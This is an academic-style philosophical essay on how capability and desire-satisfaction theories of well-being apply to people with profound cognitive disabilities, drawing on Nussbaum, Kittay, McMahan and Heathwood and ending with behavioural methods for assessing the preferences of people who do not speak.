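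Lowering the threshold would replace t_6 with a separate figure for each person, perhaps the highest level she could reach with proper support. A society could then meet the demand, and carers would know what to aim for. But somebody would have to judge how far each person could go, and people have often judged badly. In 1892 the Supreme Court of Massachusetts upheld the exclusion of a boy, John Watson, from the public schools of Cambridge. The judges accepted that he was neither harmful nor disobedient, but thought his appearance and odd behaviour would disrupt the other children's education. It was not until the early 1970s that a federal court decree obliged Pennsylvania to give children with intellectual disabilities a free and appropriate education. Officials free to set a personal threshold for a boy like Watson would probably have set it near zero and reported that they had met it.

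Formosa and Mackenzie write in *Nussbaum, Kant, and the Capabilities Approach to Dignity* that Nussbaum "vehemently rejects" a different list or threshold for people with cognitive disabilities, because she thinks respect for them requires the same standard for every citizen. Yet she uses a sliding standard for animals. In the last of her lectures, she writes that we should support an animal's capacity to frame goals and plan its life to whatever extent the animal has that capacity. So she cannot think such a standard is unworkable, and she objects only to using it among fellow citizens.

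Securing a functioning makes good sense for Sesha's health, since nobody would leave it to her to choose whether to take her seizure medicine. Nussbaum allows something similar even for competent adults. Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, collects the passages, mostly from *Women and Human Development* (2000), in which Nussbaum lets governments promote functioning directly where health, affiliation, dignity or practical reason is at stake. Examples are health and safety rules and laws against drug use. Securing Sesha's health directly needs less defence, because it does not override a decision she was able to make.

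Aiming at functioning does not work for practical reason, however, since nobody can make another person reason. Applied to the whole list, it would also leave no room for what the person likes. In Crooked Timber's *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008), Michael Bérubé borrowed a phrase from the subtitle of an article and asked what guardians should do about a disabled person's right to "eat too many donuts and take a nap". A guardian who aimed only at healthy functioning would take the doughnuts away. Play is even harder to secure this way, because sitting in front of music one has turned away from is hardly play. If a carer puts on a record, watches whether Sesha sways to it and switches it off when she does not, the carer is giving her something close to a capability, even though Sesha could not describe the choice.

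Formosa and Mackenzie report that in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum holds that justice requires a guardian for anyone whom no amount of support can bring up to the threshold for practical reason. The guardian acts as a proxy through whom the person gains access to that capability. Nussbaum presents guardianship as a way to open all the central capabilities to the person rather than to manage her incompetence. The threshold then applies to the level that Sesha and her guardian can reach together.

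This works well for some items. A guardian can sign a lease or sue a negligent hospital for Sesha, and the home or the damages are still hers. Forming a conception of the good is different, because although Sesha needs a guardian who thinks carefully about what is good for her, the thinking is the guardian's own. If we record it as Sesha's capability, her score rises without any change in what she can do. Everybody relies on other people's reasoning, but Sesha cannot dismiss her guardian the way a client can dismiss a lawyer.

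Bérubé raises a political problem in his reply to Nussbaum, *Equality, Freedom, and/or Justice for All* (2009). Disability studies tends to emphasise that disabled people should represent themselves, and her reliance on surrogates is in tension with this. The worry is more serious for his son Jamie than for Sesha, because Jamie can speak for himself and officials who can call a guardian may not bother to ask him.

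Nussbaum gradually stopped treating a shortfall in capabilities as a reason to doubt someone's humanity and came to treat it as a reason for other people to act. In the 1990s she considered certain capacities essential to being human. McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, quotes her endorsing a view she found in Aristotle, that people with severe impairments are "not really human" and that we owe them different treatment from what we owe our own species. By 2000 she was presenting the list as a set of political entitlements, with the exceptions that allow governments to promote functioning. In a 2002 draft, quoted by Kittay, she still wrote that a life without any possibility of exercising enough of the basic human activities is "not fully a human life". By 2006 she was writing that any child born into a species has the dignity of that species, whether or not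 it seems to have the usual basic capabilities. In *The capabilities of people with cognitive disabilities* (2009) she argued for political and civil rights on a basis of genuine equality, which led her to let guardians vote on behalf of people who cannot.

Separating two uses of the list would make this clearer still. The list can state what a society must support in everyone, and in that use it can be the same for all. It can also be used to test whether each person has reached every threshold. Sesha does not reach them all, and no guardian can change that. On this view, a guardian is one of the things her society owes her, and nobody has to pretend that the guardian's reasoning is Sesha's.

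### Dignity without much reasoning

Nussbaum's account of dignity is what allows her to include Sesha. Kant located human dignity in the capacity for moral reason, which he set apart from our animal nature. Nussbaum follows Aristotle and Marx instead. She regards reason as one part of how a certain kind of animal lives, alongside its need for food and company, and she thinks bodily need is part of our dignity. She concludes that people have a claim to support "in the dignity of our human need itself", whether or not they produce anything in return.

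Formosa and Mackenzie distinguish two senses of "dignity" in Nussbaum's theory. Status dignity is the standing that makes a person worthy of respect. It does not come in degrees, and a person keeps it even when she behaves foolishly. Achievement dignity depends on what a person does or the condition she is in, so she can have more or less of it. Nussbaum means status when she says that everyone has equal dignity, and achievement when she says that the capabilities are needed for a life worthy of dignity. A woman who lives in extreme poverty has the same status as anyone else, which is why it is unjust to leave her in poverty. The same reasoning applies to Sesha, although her shortfall comes partly from her impairment.

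Formosa and Mackenzie also find Nussbaum inconsistent about who has status dignity. In some places she requires a minimal capacity for agency, which she calls "active striving", and so excludes people in a persistent vegetative state and infants born without the upper parts of the brain. Elsewhere she says that any child born into a species has the dignity of that species, and she adds no such condition. Sesha hugs people and enjoys things, so she qualifies either way. The difference could matter for a person with profound disabilities who responds so faintly that observers disagree about whether she is striving for anything.

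Kittay criticized Nussbaum's list before it mentioned guardians. She inferred from the 2002 draft that Nussbaum was setting a norm for being human. Because Nussbaum accepts no trade-offs between capabilities, Kittay argued, falling short on even one would put Sesha outside the norm and cast doubt on her entitlement to equal dignity. This was a fair reading of the draft, but not of Nussbaum's later position, in which a person's status does not depend on how many capabilities they have.

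Kittay's other complaint still holds. Nussbaum says that using a single list "reminds us continually of the element of tragedy" in many such lives, and by that measure Sesha's life looks like a failure. Kittay writes that she too saw a tragedy when she first learned how severe her daughter's impairments were, but that she came to see things differently through Sesha and other disabled people, who have worked hard to persuade the public that a life with serious impairments need not be tragic. She thinks the tragedy lies in a society that excludes such people.

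Nussbaum defends her view by arguing that many of these lives contain a disharmony. Some abilities develop and others do not, and the parts of the life do not fit together without special support and good luck. Sesha's case gives this some support, because when she is in pain she cannot tell anyone where it hurts, and medical care usually begins with that question. But the disharmony already gives her carers a reason to become better at detecting pain. Calling her life tragic adds nothing to that reason, and it contradicts the judgment of the people who know her best. Her parents are not impartial, but they have seen far more of her life than Nussbaum has.

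Kittay grounds dignity in relationships rather than in anything a person can do. Human beings devote themselves to the sick, the disabled and the frail more than any other species does. Each of us, in her phrase, is "some mother's child", someone whose worth another person has recognised by caring for her. This includes Sesha. Kittay accepts that an infant whom nobody would have been willing to look after did not yet bear equal dignity in her strong sense, though it may share in the dignity of the human group. This is a serious problem for her account, because the infant loses its standing through other people's indifference, which is the result that critics of the social contract were trying to avoid.

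There is a similar dispute about dementia. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker uses a capability account of dignity to identify what threatens people with dementia and what their carers can do about it. Hojjat Soofi objects that people with intellectual impairments may be unable to exercise the capabilities, or may lack access to them, so the account excludes the people it is supposed to help. He also doubts that it gives carers practical guidance. Jecker replies that his premises are too narrow to support a verdict on capability accounts in general, because they rest on Nussbaum's version and on a Kantian idea of dignity as rational agency. She is right that his conclusion does not follow for every such account. A nurse can use the list of capabilities to notice that a patient has lost all contact with music or with her friends, without supposing that the patient has less worth. Soofi's is a good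 objection to any account that requires people to have the capabilities in order to have the status of dignity.

### Sesha and the happy chimpanzee

Nussbaum gives another reason for the single list. Sesha, she writes, is "crucially unlike a happy chimpanzee", because her capabilities are out of step with those of most members of her species community. Nobody thinks a chimpanzee living among its own kind with enough to eat has missed out by never learning to read, but Nussbaum thinks Sesha has missed out. In a passage of *Frontiers of Justice* that Begon quotes, Nussbaum says we would cure Sesha's condition if we could, because it is "good, indeed important" that human beings have the abilities Sesha lacks. She leaves open whether the same is true of Down syndrome, Asperger's, blindness and deafness.

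Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher best known for his writing on animals, sees this kind of argument as prejudice in favour of one's own species. If a human being and a chimpanzee have similar mental capacities, he finds no reason to give the human being's interests more weight. Most people feel certain that there is a moral difference between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* contrasts three attitudes to such certainty. Kittay holds that no argument should move us from our firmest convictions about how to treat cognitively disabled people, McMahan would examine even those convictions, and Singer gives them no presumptive authority.

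The charge is not easy to make against Nussbaum, because she thinks justice covers animals too. She wants human guardians to be able to go to court on animals' behalf, and she holds that animals are entitled to a legal status as beings with dignity "whether they understand that status or not". Still, she has to explain why her view gives different entitlements to a human being and a chimpanzee of equal ability.

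Her best answer, which Formosa and Mackenzie quote, is that the species norm matters because it picks out "the political and social community" where a person's life will go well or badly. A chimpanzee can do well among other chimpanzees, none of which talks. Sesha lives among people who talk, sign forms, hold property and pass laws, and what happens to her depends on all of these activities. She cannot move to a society where her abilities are typical. So, unlike a chimpanzee living with its own kind, she needs other people to make up the difference.

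This is a respectable reply to Singer, since it points to a difference in circumstances and not to biology alone. But it supports less than Nussbaum wants. It shows why Sesha needs an advocate and a carer who understands her, without showing that being able to reason about the good would be valuable to her in itself, as the remark about a cure assumes. The reply would also give a chimpanzee brought up in a human household some of the same claims, though Nussbaum could probably accept that.

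### Measuring a life by its own potential

McMahan thinks the comparison with other human beings is a mistake. He distinguishes a creature's level of well-being from its fortune, which is how well or badly off it is by some suitable standard. A contented dog has a fairly low level of well-being but is not unfortunate. The usual explanation is that the dog is doing well for a dog, whereas a human being at the same level would be doing badly for a human being. McMahan calls this the Species Norm Account and tries to refute it with counterexamples.

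In one thought experiment, scientists give a chimpanzee the mind of a ten-year-old child. Some years later, it suffers brain damage and goes back to living contentedly among ordinary chimpanzees. It is now doing well for a chimpanzee, yet it seems to have suffered a terrible misfortune. If enhanced chimpanzees bred until they outnumbered ordinary ones, the ordinary ones would fall below the norm for their species and become unfortunate, although nothing in their lives had changed.

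McMahan added further difficulties in *Radical Cognitive Limitation*. Our remotest ancestors may have had minds closer to a chimpanzee's than to ours. If the norm rises as the species evolves, their lives have been getting worse since they died. The norm cannot be that of a healthy adult either, because all small children would then be badly off. If we adjust it for age, we can no longer say that the ordinary mental decline of extreme old age is a misfortune.

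He also argues that high intelligence is only statistically part of human nature, since some human beings lack even the potential for it. Saying that they are *supposed* to have it is already a value judgment. Nussbaum would agree, because she describes her conception of human nature as ethical and evaluative from the outset. So she cannot justify an item on the list just by saying that it is characteristic of human beings. She has to argue that each capability is worth having for the person concerned, which is easy enough with health and play but much harder with practical reason in Sesha's case.

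McMahan himself proposes that fortune depends on how a creature's well-being compares with the best that its highest capacities, or the potential it was born with, would allow. Simplifying, we can write fortune as F = w/W, where w is someone's well-being and W is the highest level open to her. Suppose W is 100 for most people and 30 for a woman with a profound disability from birth. If most people are at 70 and she is at 12, their fortune is 0.7 and hers is 0.4. In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, he suggests equality of fortune as a principle that could cover both groups. In this example, it would mean raising her well-being to 21.

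His conclusion in the 1996 article was less generous. He argued that people with the most severe disabilities from birth may be doing well by their own standard, and that if so, they are not unfortunate and justice does not require special compensation for them. He acknowledges a problem with the later principle, which seems to apply to animals as well. If no stronger principle of equality covers both groups of human beings, it is doubtful that the two groups have the same moral status.

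McMahan lists four objections to measuring fortune by potential and admits that he cannot answer them all. First, suppose that one infant has suffered brain damage, another was born without the potential to develop, and neither will ever develop further. On his account only the infant with brain damage is unfortunate, which seems arbitrary. Second, the account makes that infant as badly off as Bertrand Russell would have been if a stroke had reduced him to the same level, although losing great abilities seems worse than losing the prospect of them. Third, the account could imply that every normal baby is unfortunate, which he avoids by counting only potential that a person has lost or failed to realise. Fourth, it is hard to say what belongs to someone's native potential. If a missing chemical would improve a person's thinking, we tend to say that the potential was there all along, but McMahan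 cannot find a clear line between supplying the chemical and growing new brain tissue.

This last difficulty matters a great deal in practice because nobody can observe W. Carers and doctors estimate it, and an estimate that is too low makes a poor life look like a success. Even Nussbaum, who was sympathetic to Jamie, guessed too low. A single list for everyone guards against this error because expecting less of a person does not lower the standard.

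The formula also has odd implications for treatment. Suppose a new therapy raised the woman's W from 30 to 60 and her well-being from 24 to 36. Her well-being would rise by half, but her fortune would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. McMahan could say that her well-being is a reason to treat her whatever happens to her fortune. That is surely right, but it means that fortune cannot be her carers' only aim.

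McMahan's example of Russell similarly shows that the strength of a person's claim to help, as a matter of justice, does not always match how unfortunate she is. McMahan infers that it would matter more to restore Russell's brain after his stroke than to restore the infant's. Perhaps the stroke is a worse misfortune for Russell than for a dull man who ends up in the same state. But most of us would think a health service unjust if it ranked patients for the same operation by how brilliant they used to be.

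McMahan and Kittay reach similar conclusions about misfortune from opposite starting points. McMahan thinks that a person whose abilities have been limited from birth is not unfortunate just because other people can do more, and Kittay thinks that her daughter Sesha's life is not tragic. McMahan's argument would apply to Sesha even if she does not belong to the group he has in mind. McMahan and Kittay are right, and Nussbaum could concede the point without giving up much. Sesha's claims to health care, company, play and protection from humiliation do not require that her life be a failed version of someone else's, because they rest on her needs and on the society she lives in.

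### Control in place of functioning

Begon would keep the capability approach but change its definition of a capability. Nussbaum understands a capability as the opportunity to achieve a particular valuable functioning. This works for a celibate monk, who could have sex and chooses not to, but not for an asexual person, who feels no sexual desire and so has no real opportunity for the sexual satisfaction that Nussbaum includes under bodily integrity. Some autistic people similarly lack a real opportunity to imagine another person's situation, which Nussbaum includes under affiliation. Many people in both groups think their lives are going perfectly well.

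These cases are a problem for the overlapping consensus, which Nussbaum relies on for part of her justification and which Stark attacked on other grounds. Asexual and autistic people would have to agree that something they cannot do is essential to any dignified life. Offering them a treatment that they are free to refuse does not solve the problem. Begon objects to the reason for the offer, that they need the treatment to live with dignity, though not to the offer itself, which some people would welcome. She gives the example of explaining religious freedom to an atheist, who can accept that worship matters in some reasonable ways of life but has no reason to accept that it is essential to every decent one.

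She therefore defines a capability as the opportunity to control some central area of one's life. The areas are close to Nussbaum's, but nobody decides in advance what a person should do in them. A deaf woman would be entitled to control over her sensory experience. This might mean a cochlear implant, or equally teaching in a suitable medium, an interpreter and traffic signals she can see.

One objection to this is that it imposes a belief in autonomy on people who do not share it. Begon answers that any liberal theory has to assume that autonomy is valuable, and that people may use their control to choose a life that offers them few choices. Another objection is that it would let people seriously harm themselves. She accepts this consequence, even for an adult who wants a surgeon to remove a healthy limb, and counts it as an advantage of taking liberalism seriously.

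Begon's examples are nearly all people who can form a view of their own good and defend it against doctors and philosophers. Sesha appears in the article only in a footnote to Nussbaum's remark about a cure. If control means setting one's own ends, as Begon often puts it, her proposal makes Sesha's position worse. On Nussbaum's definition, Sesha falls short on practical reason and a few other items, but she can have play, pleasure and affection in full. On Begon's definition, every item requires something like practical reason, so Sesha would fall short on all of them.

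A more modest idea of control would include Sesha. She has some control over her meals if a carer waits to see whether she opens her mouth before lifting the spoon, and less if the carer keeps to a timetable. A large switch that started her music would give her more control. Kittay says that her daughter has few ways of refusing what others do to her, though other people could give her more. Control in this sense is the extent to which her likes and dislikes determine what happens to her. It does not require a conception of the good, but the people around her can give it to her only if they can tell what she likes.

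## Preference satisfaction when a person cannot say what she prefers

If Sesha's likes and dislikes ought to determine what happens to her, a theory that equates her good with getting what she prefers may suit her better than a list of capabilities. Economists did much to establish this theory, as Heathwood recounts in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014). Early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou thought welfare consisted of states of mind, which they measured indirectly with money. Later economists dropped the states of mind and equated welfare with the satisfaction of preferences. John Harsanyi wrote that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

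People who hold the theory often combine three claims:

- the welfare claim: a person's good consists in the satisfaction of her preferences;
- the information claim: the preferences that count are the ones she would have if she knew the facts and reasoned well;
- the evidence claim: other people can learn what she prefers from what she says or chooses.

A person can accept some of these three claims and reject others. Pigou relied on a version of the evidence claim without accepting the welfare claim, and Heathwood accepts the welfare claim but rejects the information claim. The information claim also makes the evidence claim harder to believe, even when applied to ordinary adults. If a man doesn't know he has a food allergy, his order in a restaurant shows what he wants but not what he would want if he knew.

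### Wanting without saying so

The welfare claim applies to Sesha only if she can prefer things without stating a preference. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses of wanting. In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, and how much she wants it depends on what she would choose it over. In the other sense, she wants what genuinely attracts her, so she is enthusiastic about it and tends to view it with pleasure. Suppose you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you let your friend have it by insisting that you are full. You wanted your friend to have it in the behavioural sense, but you were attracted to eating it yourself. Heathwood argues that only attraction matters to welfare, which explains why giving up the slice was a sacrifice.

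Economists favour the behavioural sense, partly because they can observe choices, but it suits Sesha badly. She depends on other people to offer her options, and it may be meaningless to ask which of two homes she would choose if she cannot picture either. It is much easier to see what attracts her. Her behaviour may even show this more reliably than an ordinary adult's choices would, since politeness is unlikely to make her turn down something she craves.

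Behaviour can still mislead. Heathwood discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off. Quinn cannot see that this state gives the man any reason to turn on radios. A man with a profound disability who spends his afternoons flicking a light switch might be in a similar state, or the light might delight him. If the light delights him, flicking the switch is good for him, however pointless it looks to his carers. *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* defends the view that a desire matters to welfare if something about its object attracts the person who has it. On that view, the man need not be able to explain the attraction.

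Some people may enjoy a warm bath without ever thinking about baths beforehand. A desire theorist can include them by adopting a view Heathwood describes, on which an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants to be having it. The bath then satisfies a desire while it lasts. If all of a person's desires are like this, the theory has nearly the same implications for her as hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain affect how well a life goes.

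### An informed Sesha

The information claim is meant to deal with people who want things that are bad for them. In Heathwood's example, a man wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If he knew, he would probably stop wanting it. The correction is small because he learns one fact and keeps his character, tastes and plans.

Suppose that Sesha pushes away the medicine that prevents her seizures. To see why she should take it, she would have to understand what a seizure is, that a medicine can prevent one, and that she will still be here next week. A woman who could reason about all this might also want privacy, a job or a vote, and water play might bore her. We could learn very little from that woman's wants about what is good for Sesha.

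It is also unclear which woman we should imagine. Kittay invents Abby, a counterpart to Sesha without a cognitive disability, who is in effect an informed Sesha. Kittay wonders whether the director who moved Sesha's bedroom was projecting onto her the feelings of a non-disabled woman of the same age. But Abby's feelings would depend on how modest she is, and nothing about Sesha determines how modest Abby would be.

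The philosopher James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, makes a similar objection. Griffin might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but he may need to educate his palate before he gets anything out of it, so giving it to him now would be no favour. He could acquire the taste, whereas Sesha could never learn to enjoy much of what she would want if she were informed.

Peter Railton's version of the information claim avoids this problem. He asks what a person's fully informed self would want her actual self to want. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk when clear liquids would help him. A fully informed Lonnie would want the sick Lonnie to want clear liquids. Similarly, an informed Sesha might recommend the medicine and plenty of music for the actual Sesha, but not the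 vote.

But this adviser may not wish her well. Heathwood imagines one with such contempt for his own uninformed self that he would rather that self were shot than left to live like that. The worry is serious in Sesha's case. McMahan quotes Aristotle's remark that nobody would choose to live with a child's intellect, however much he enjoyed what children enjoy. An adviser with an ordinary adult mind might feel the same about Sesha's life and give advice out of horror at it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), the belief that certain disabilities are almost as bad as death has contributed to the denial of life-saving treatment to disabled newborns. We could stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for Sesha. But the account would then be circular, because it would explain what is good for her as whatever someone who wants what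 is good for her would recommend.

Connie Rosati has two further objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review of her work. She argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that a person may not care what her adviser wants. A woman without empathy, for example, may ignore an adviser who feels how much she hurts her friends by pointing out their faults. Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. To compare two very different lives, the adviser would have to appreciate each as someone living it would, and that takes a different character for each life. An adviser who could do both would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

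Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that whether real people would care about the advice is an empirical question. We can be fairly confident that Sesha could not care what an imaginary adviser wanted, because she could not understand the idea of one. The adviser would also need to know what a song is like for someone without language, while still having enough language to give advice.

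Norlin also suggests a more modest version, in which being fully informed means knowing everything that the person can know. For Sesha, this would mostly mean having tried things. A woman who has never been in a swimming pool has no informed preference about swimming, but her carers can help her form one by taking her into the water and watching how she responds. Zhuang describes a man, David, who may have no feeling for music, although a fully informed David would love it. Zhuang objects that satisfying the informed David's interests does not seem to benefit the actual David. On the modest version, the sensible course is to take David to a concert and see whether he enjoys it.

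The case of the medicine remains unresolved, since trying it would not teach Sesha what it is for. Heathwood has a simpler answer that does not require an informed self. Eating a pie that will make him ill is good in itself for a man who craves it, but bad for him overall, because the illness will frustrate many of his later desires. Similarly, refusing a bitter medicine gives Sesha something she wants now, but a seizure may hurt her and keep her from things she enjoys. Heathwood's answer requires only her carers to know this.

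### The comparison with infants

Someone who likes the information claim could keep it for ordinary adults and apply a different theory to Sesha. In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, Lin gives a reason to be wary of such divisions. He criticises theories on which nothing is good for a person unless she has a mentally demanding attitude towards it, such as valuing it, which involves believing it is good. Newborns cannot value anything in this sense, but their lives can go well, so a simpler theory (Lin's example is hedonism) must be true of them.

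Lin then imagines a baby whose life is full of pleasure. The baby grows up until he is able to value things, but for a while he values nothing, and his life is as pleasant as before. If the demanding theory starts to apply to him once he can value things, his welfare falls from very high to zero at best, merely because he has gained an ability. Lin finds this implausible and concludes that a simple theory is true of adults as well. In *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017), he uses newborns to test nearly every theory that makes welfare depend on a person's attitudes.

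*In defence of welfare subjectivism* still defends a divided theory, in which a person's welfare depends on her judgments about what is good for her if she can make such judgments, and on her desires if she cannot. Lin's growing baby is an awkward case for any theory that switches from desires to judgments. But the disagreement is mainly about people who can make these judgments. Both sides can accept that Sesha's life goes well when she gets what she wants and enjoys.

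Comparing Sesha with an infant is useful only up to a point, because a newborn has hardly any settled tastes. Sesha has had more than thirty years to develop hers, and the people around her have had as long to learn them.

### Few wants, easily satisfied

Someone who wants very little is easy to satisfy, but she may not be well off even when she gets it all. Suppose that a woman with a profound disability has 5 wants and gets all of them, while her brother has 100 and gets 60, and count every want equally. She is better off than he is if welfare is the share of wants satisfied (100 per cent against 60), but much worse off if it is the number satisfied (5 against 60). No amount of money will raise her number unless she comes to want more. On either measure, a government that tried only to raise total welfare would spend its next pound on her brother.

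Using the share of preferences satisfied has another bad result, since a care home could keep its score high by preventing its residents from discovering anything new to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on a desire theory, people become better off when they replace their goals with ones that are easier to satisfy. Poor options can lead anyone to want less, but a woman who depends on others for every outing is less able to look for something better.

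If we count satisfied wants instead, her carers have a reason to take her swimming, because her life will go better if she loves it. This may seem to make it too easy to benefit people. Derek Parfit imagines making someone addicted to a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful, then supplying it every morning. The addict's desire is satisfied each day, but the addict does not seem to benefit. Heathwood's distinction helps answer this objection, because the addict is driven to take the drug without finding it attractive, whereas the woman enjoys swimming.

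Counting wants equally also ignores their strength. Most desire theorists think satisfying a stronger desire does a person more good, so a song that fills the woman with delight may matter more than a dozen of her brother's mild wishes. McMahan considers a similar hedonist argument that if people with very limited minds can feel as much physical pleasure as anyone else, their best possible lives may be as good as anyone's. He points out that this would also be true of some animals, and he rejects hedonism. A desire theorist who gives enough weight to strength would face the same comparison with animals and could accept it.

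The objection is most serious when someone also assumes that a just society should spend its money wherever it will satisfy the most preferences. If Sesha is content with music and company, that is a good sign about her well-being. Her contentment becomes a problem only if officials treat it as a reason to spend the money on someone else.

### The silent resident

A simpler fault is that a sum of reported preferences leaves out anyone who reports nothing. In a hypothetical home, Ann, Ben, Cora and Dee live together, and Dee does not speak. The manager has two possible budgets, one that pays for a minibus for outings and one that pays for an extra evening carer, who would have time to play music with the residents. The manager asks everyone to score both budgets from 0 to 10 and plans to choose the one with the higher total. In this example, a point represents the same amount of welfare for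 each resident.

| | Minibus | Evening carer |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 5 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 |
| Cora | 3 | 6 |
| Total without Dee | 18 | 16 |
| Total with Dee entered as indifferent (5 and 5) | 23 | 21 |
| Total with a proxy's scores for Dee (2 and 8) | 20 | 24 |

If the manager leaves Dee out, the minibus wins by 2 points. Entering Dee as indifferent looks fairer, and the manager can then report that she counted all four residents, but the minibus still wins by 2 because Dee's equal scores cancel out. The result would also be the same if a kind carer, knowing only that Dee always seems happy, gave both options a 9 on her behalf. So a resident who is easily contented can have as little influence on the decision as one whom the manager ignores.

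The proxy in the last row is a carer who has often seen Dee become distressed in vehicles and calm down when she hears music. The proxy's scores put the evening carer 4 points ahead of the minibus. Suppose the proxy has probability p of being right, and that Dee is indifferent if the proxy is wrong. Dee's expected preference for the evening carer is then 6p points, which outweighs the other residents' 2-point preference for the minibus if p is greater than 1/3. The manager can therefore reasonably choose the evening carer even if she thinks the proxy is more likely to be wrong than right.

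A different proxy, who loves outings herself, might enter 8 and 4 for Dee, and the minibus would win by 26 to 20. The proxy's own tastes would then have determined the result, even though the scores were recorded as Dee's. Kittay acknowledges that Sesha's carers run the same risk. Using a proxy is still better than recording Dee as indifferent, which is also a guess but isn't based on watching her.

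None of this counts against the welfare claim. The mistake is to treat what people report as a complete record of what they prefer. If the first proxy is right about Dee, the welfare claim implies that the evening carer would be better for her by 6 points, even if nobody reports it. On the manager's rule, that outweighs the other residents' 2-point preference for the minibus. It would not if they preferred the minibus by more than 6 points.

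### For whom the claims fail

All three claims hold reasonably well for Jamie Bérubé, who can say what he wants and change his mind as he learns more. His reports need the same caution as anyone else's.

For Sesha, the welfare claim is at least partly right, because getting what she likes is good for her, whether or not other things are too. The information claim fails if it requires her to be fully informed, and is useful only as advice to let her try things. The evidence claim fails for statements, since she makes none, and holds for her behaviour only as far as other people can interpret it.

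The hardest case is a man with such profound disabilities that years of close attention have revealed nothing he likes or dislikes. The evidence claim fails completely for him. If he has no preferences, the welfare claim implies that nothing is good or bad for him, and his carers would need some other reason to think that keeping him warm benefits him. But he may have preferences that nobody has yet learned to recognise.

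## How the preferences of people who do not speak are found out

In the 1980s, behavioural psychologists began looking systematically for the preferences of people who do not speak, mainly because they needed rewards to use in teaching. A teacher can reward a pupil for each attempt to hold a spoon, but only with something the pupil wants, and a pupil who does not speak cannot tell the teacher what that is. Their method, called systematic preference assessment, is to offer a person things repeatedly and count her responses.

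### Offering, counting and testing

The tester begins with a dozen or more items, often suggested by people who know the person, such as pudding, a vibrating cushion or a particular song. The tester presents one item and waits a few seconds. If the person reaches for it or leans towards it, the tester records an approach and lets them have it for a moment. Pushing it away or turning the head counts as avoidance. If the person does nothing, the tester may guide their hand to the item, in case they have not realised what it is, and offer it again. The tester offers each item several times in a mixed order, and its score is the share of offers on which the person approached it.

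In 1985, Pace, Ivancic and colleagues assessed the preferences of six people with profound disabilities by offering them 16 items. They classed an item as preferred if the person approached it on at least 80 per cent of offers. *Assessing Preferences for Animals in Children with Autism*, which includes a short history of the method, counts their study among the first attempts to assess preferences in people who do not speak.

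People also reach for things out of habit or curiosity, so Pace and colleagues added a second stage, using the items as rewards. The tester picks a simple action, such as pressing a switch, and counts how often the person does it without a reward. Then she gives the person the item after each press. If the rate rises from two presses a minute to nine, say, and drops again when she stops giving the item, the person is working to get it. The preferred items generally worked better as rewards than the others.

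Offering items one at a time works poorly for people who reach for almost everything. A woman who approaches music, pudding and a foam ball nine times out of ten each gives all three the same score, though she may like one of them far more. In 1992 Fisher, Piazza and colleagues offered items two at a time, so that people had to choose between them. Pairing each of n items once with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 offers, or 120 for 16 items. The researchers tried both methods with four people with severe or profound disabilities, then let each person earn either of two items by different actions. Offering pairs separated the items more clearly and better predicted which ones people would work for.

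When options are offered in pairs, someone who always reaches to the right will seem to have no favourites, so the tester has to swap the sides. The test also only ranks the options. A man who dislikes both radio stations on offer may still pick the one he dislikes less, and unless the tester accepts "neither" as an answer, she will record a preference for it.

People's tastes change, and so do the results of preference tests. *A systematic review of research on stability of preference assessment outcomes* (2021) reviews 20 studies that repeated an assessment at least a day later. The results were most stable when the repeat came within 8 to 30 days and when the tester offered items in pairs. A list of favourite things in a care plan from two years ago is therefore poor evidence of what someone likes now. When two results differ, it is hard to know whether the person's tastes have changed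 or one of the tests was wrong, and only more testing can help.

Tests that depend on reaching often fail with people who can hardly move or see, but some of these people can use a switch. *Basic Technology to Support Stimulation Access, Activity, and Correct Posture* (Lancioni, 2026) describes nine adults aged 27 to 59 with severe or profound intellectual disability, all blind or with very poor sight. Each sat at a desk with two pressure sensors that started different music. They started between 94.7 and 99.4 per cent of the pieces without a research assistant's help when they had the equipment, and between 0 and 24.5 per cent when they did not.

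Those high percentages are weaker evidence that the participants loved music than they seem, because a smartphone gave them an instruction to listen to music and repeated it every ten seconds until they pressed a switch. The percentages mainly show that people whom staff described as passive could operate the switches. The videos are better evidence of enjoyment, because eight of the nine participants smiled, turned towards the music or moved in time to it more often in these sessions than in sessions in their usual activity room.

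For five of the nine, the music also stopped whenever they slumped forward. Physiotherapists had good reasons to want them upright, and their posture improved a great deal. But when other people find out what someone likes, they also gain a way of getting her to do what they want. Preference assessment was originally meant to find rewards for training, so a carer who uses it to plan a pleasant afternoon is using it for a different purpose.

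The method can test preferences for social interaction as well as for objects. Newman, Roscoe and Schaefer (2026), in *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment for Identifying Reinforcing Forms*, showed two autistic participants pairs of pictures of different kinds of social interaction, then used the interactions as rewards for tasks of increasing difficulty. The kinds each participant had preferred worked better as rewards. Many people with profound disabilities do not understand what a picture stands for, so they could not choose this way. A tester could instead offer them the interactions themselves, for instance by having one carer sing and another clap, and watch which carer the person turns to.

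### How much carers know

Early researchers checked how accurately carers, the obvious people to ask, could report a person's preferences. In 1988 Green, Reid and colleagues assessed the preferences of seven people with profound disabilities by offering them items, and separately asked staff what each person liked. The staff's answers did not match the test results. In a second experiment, with five people, the items staff had picked worked as rewards only if the person had also consistently approached them in the test.

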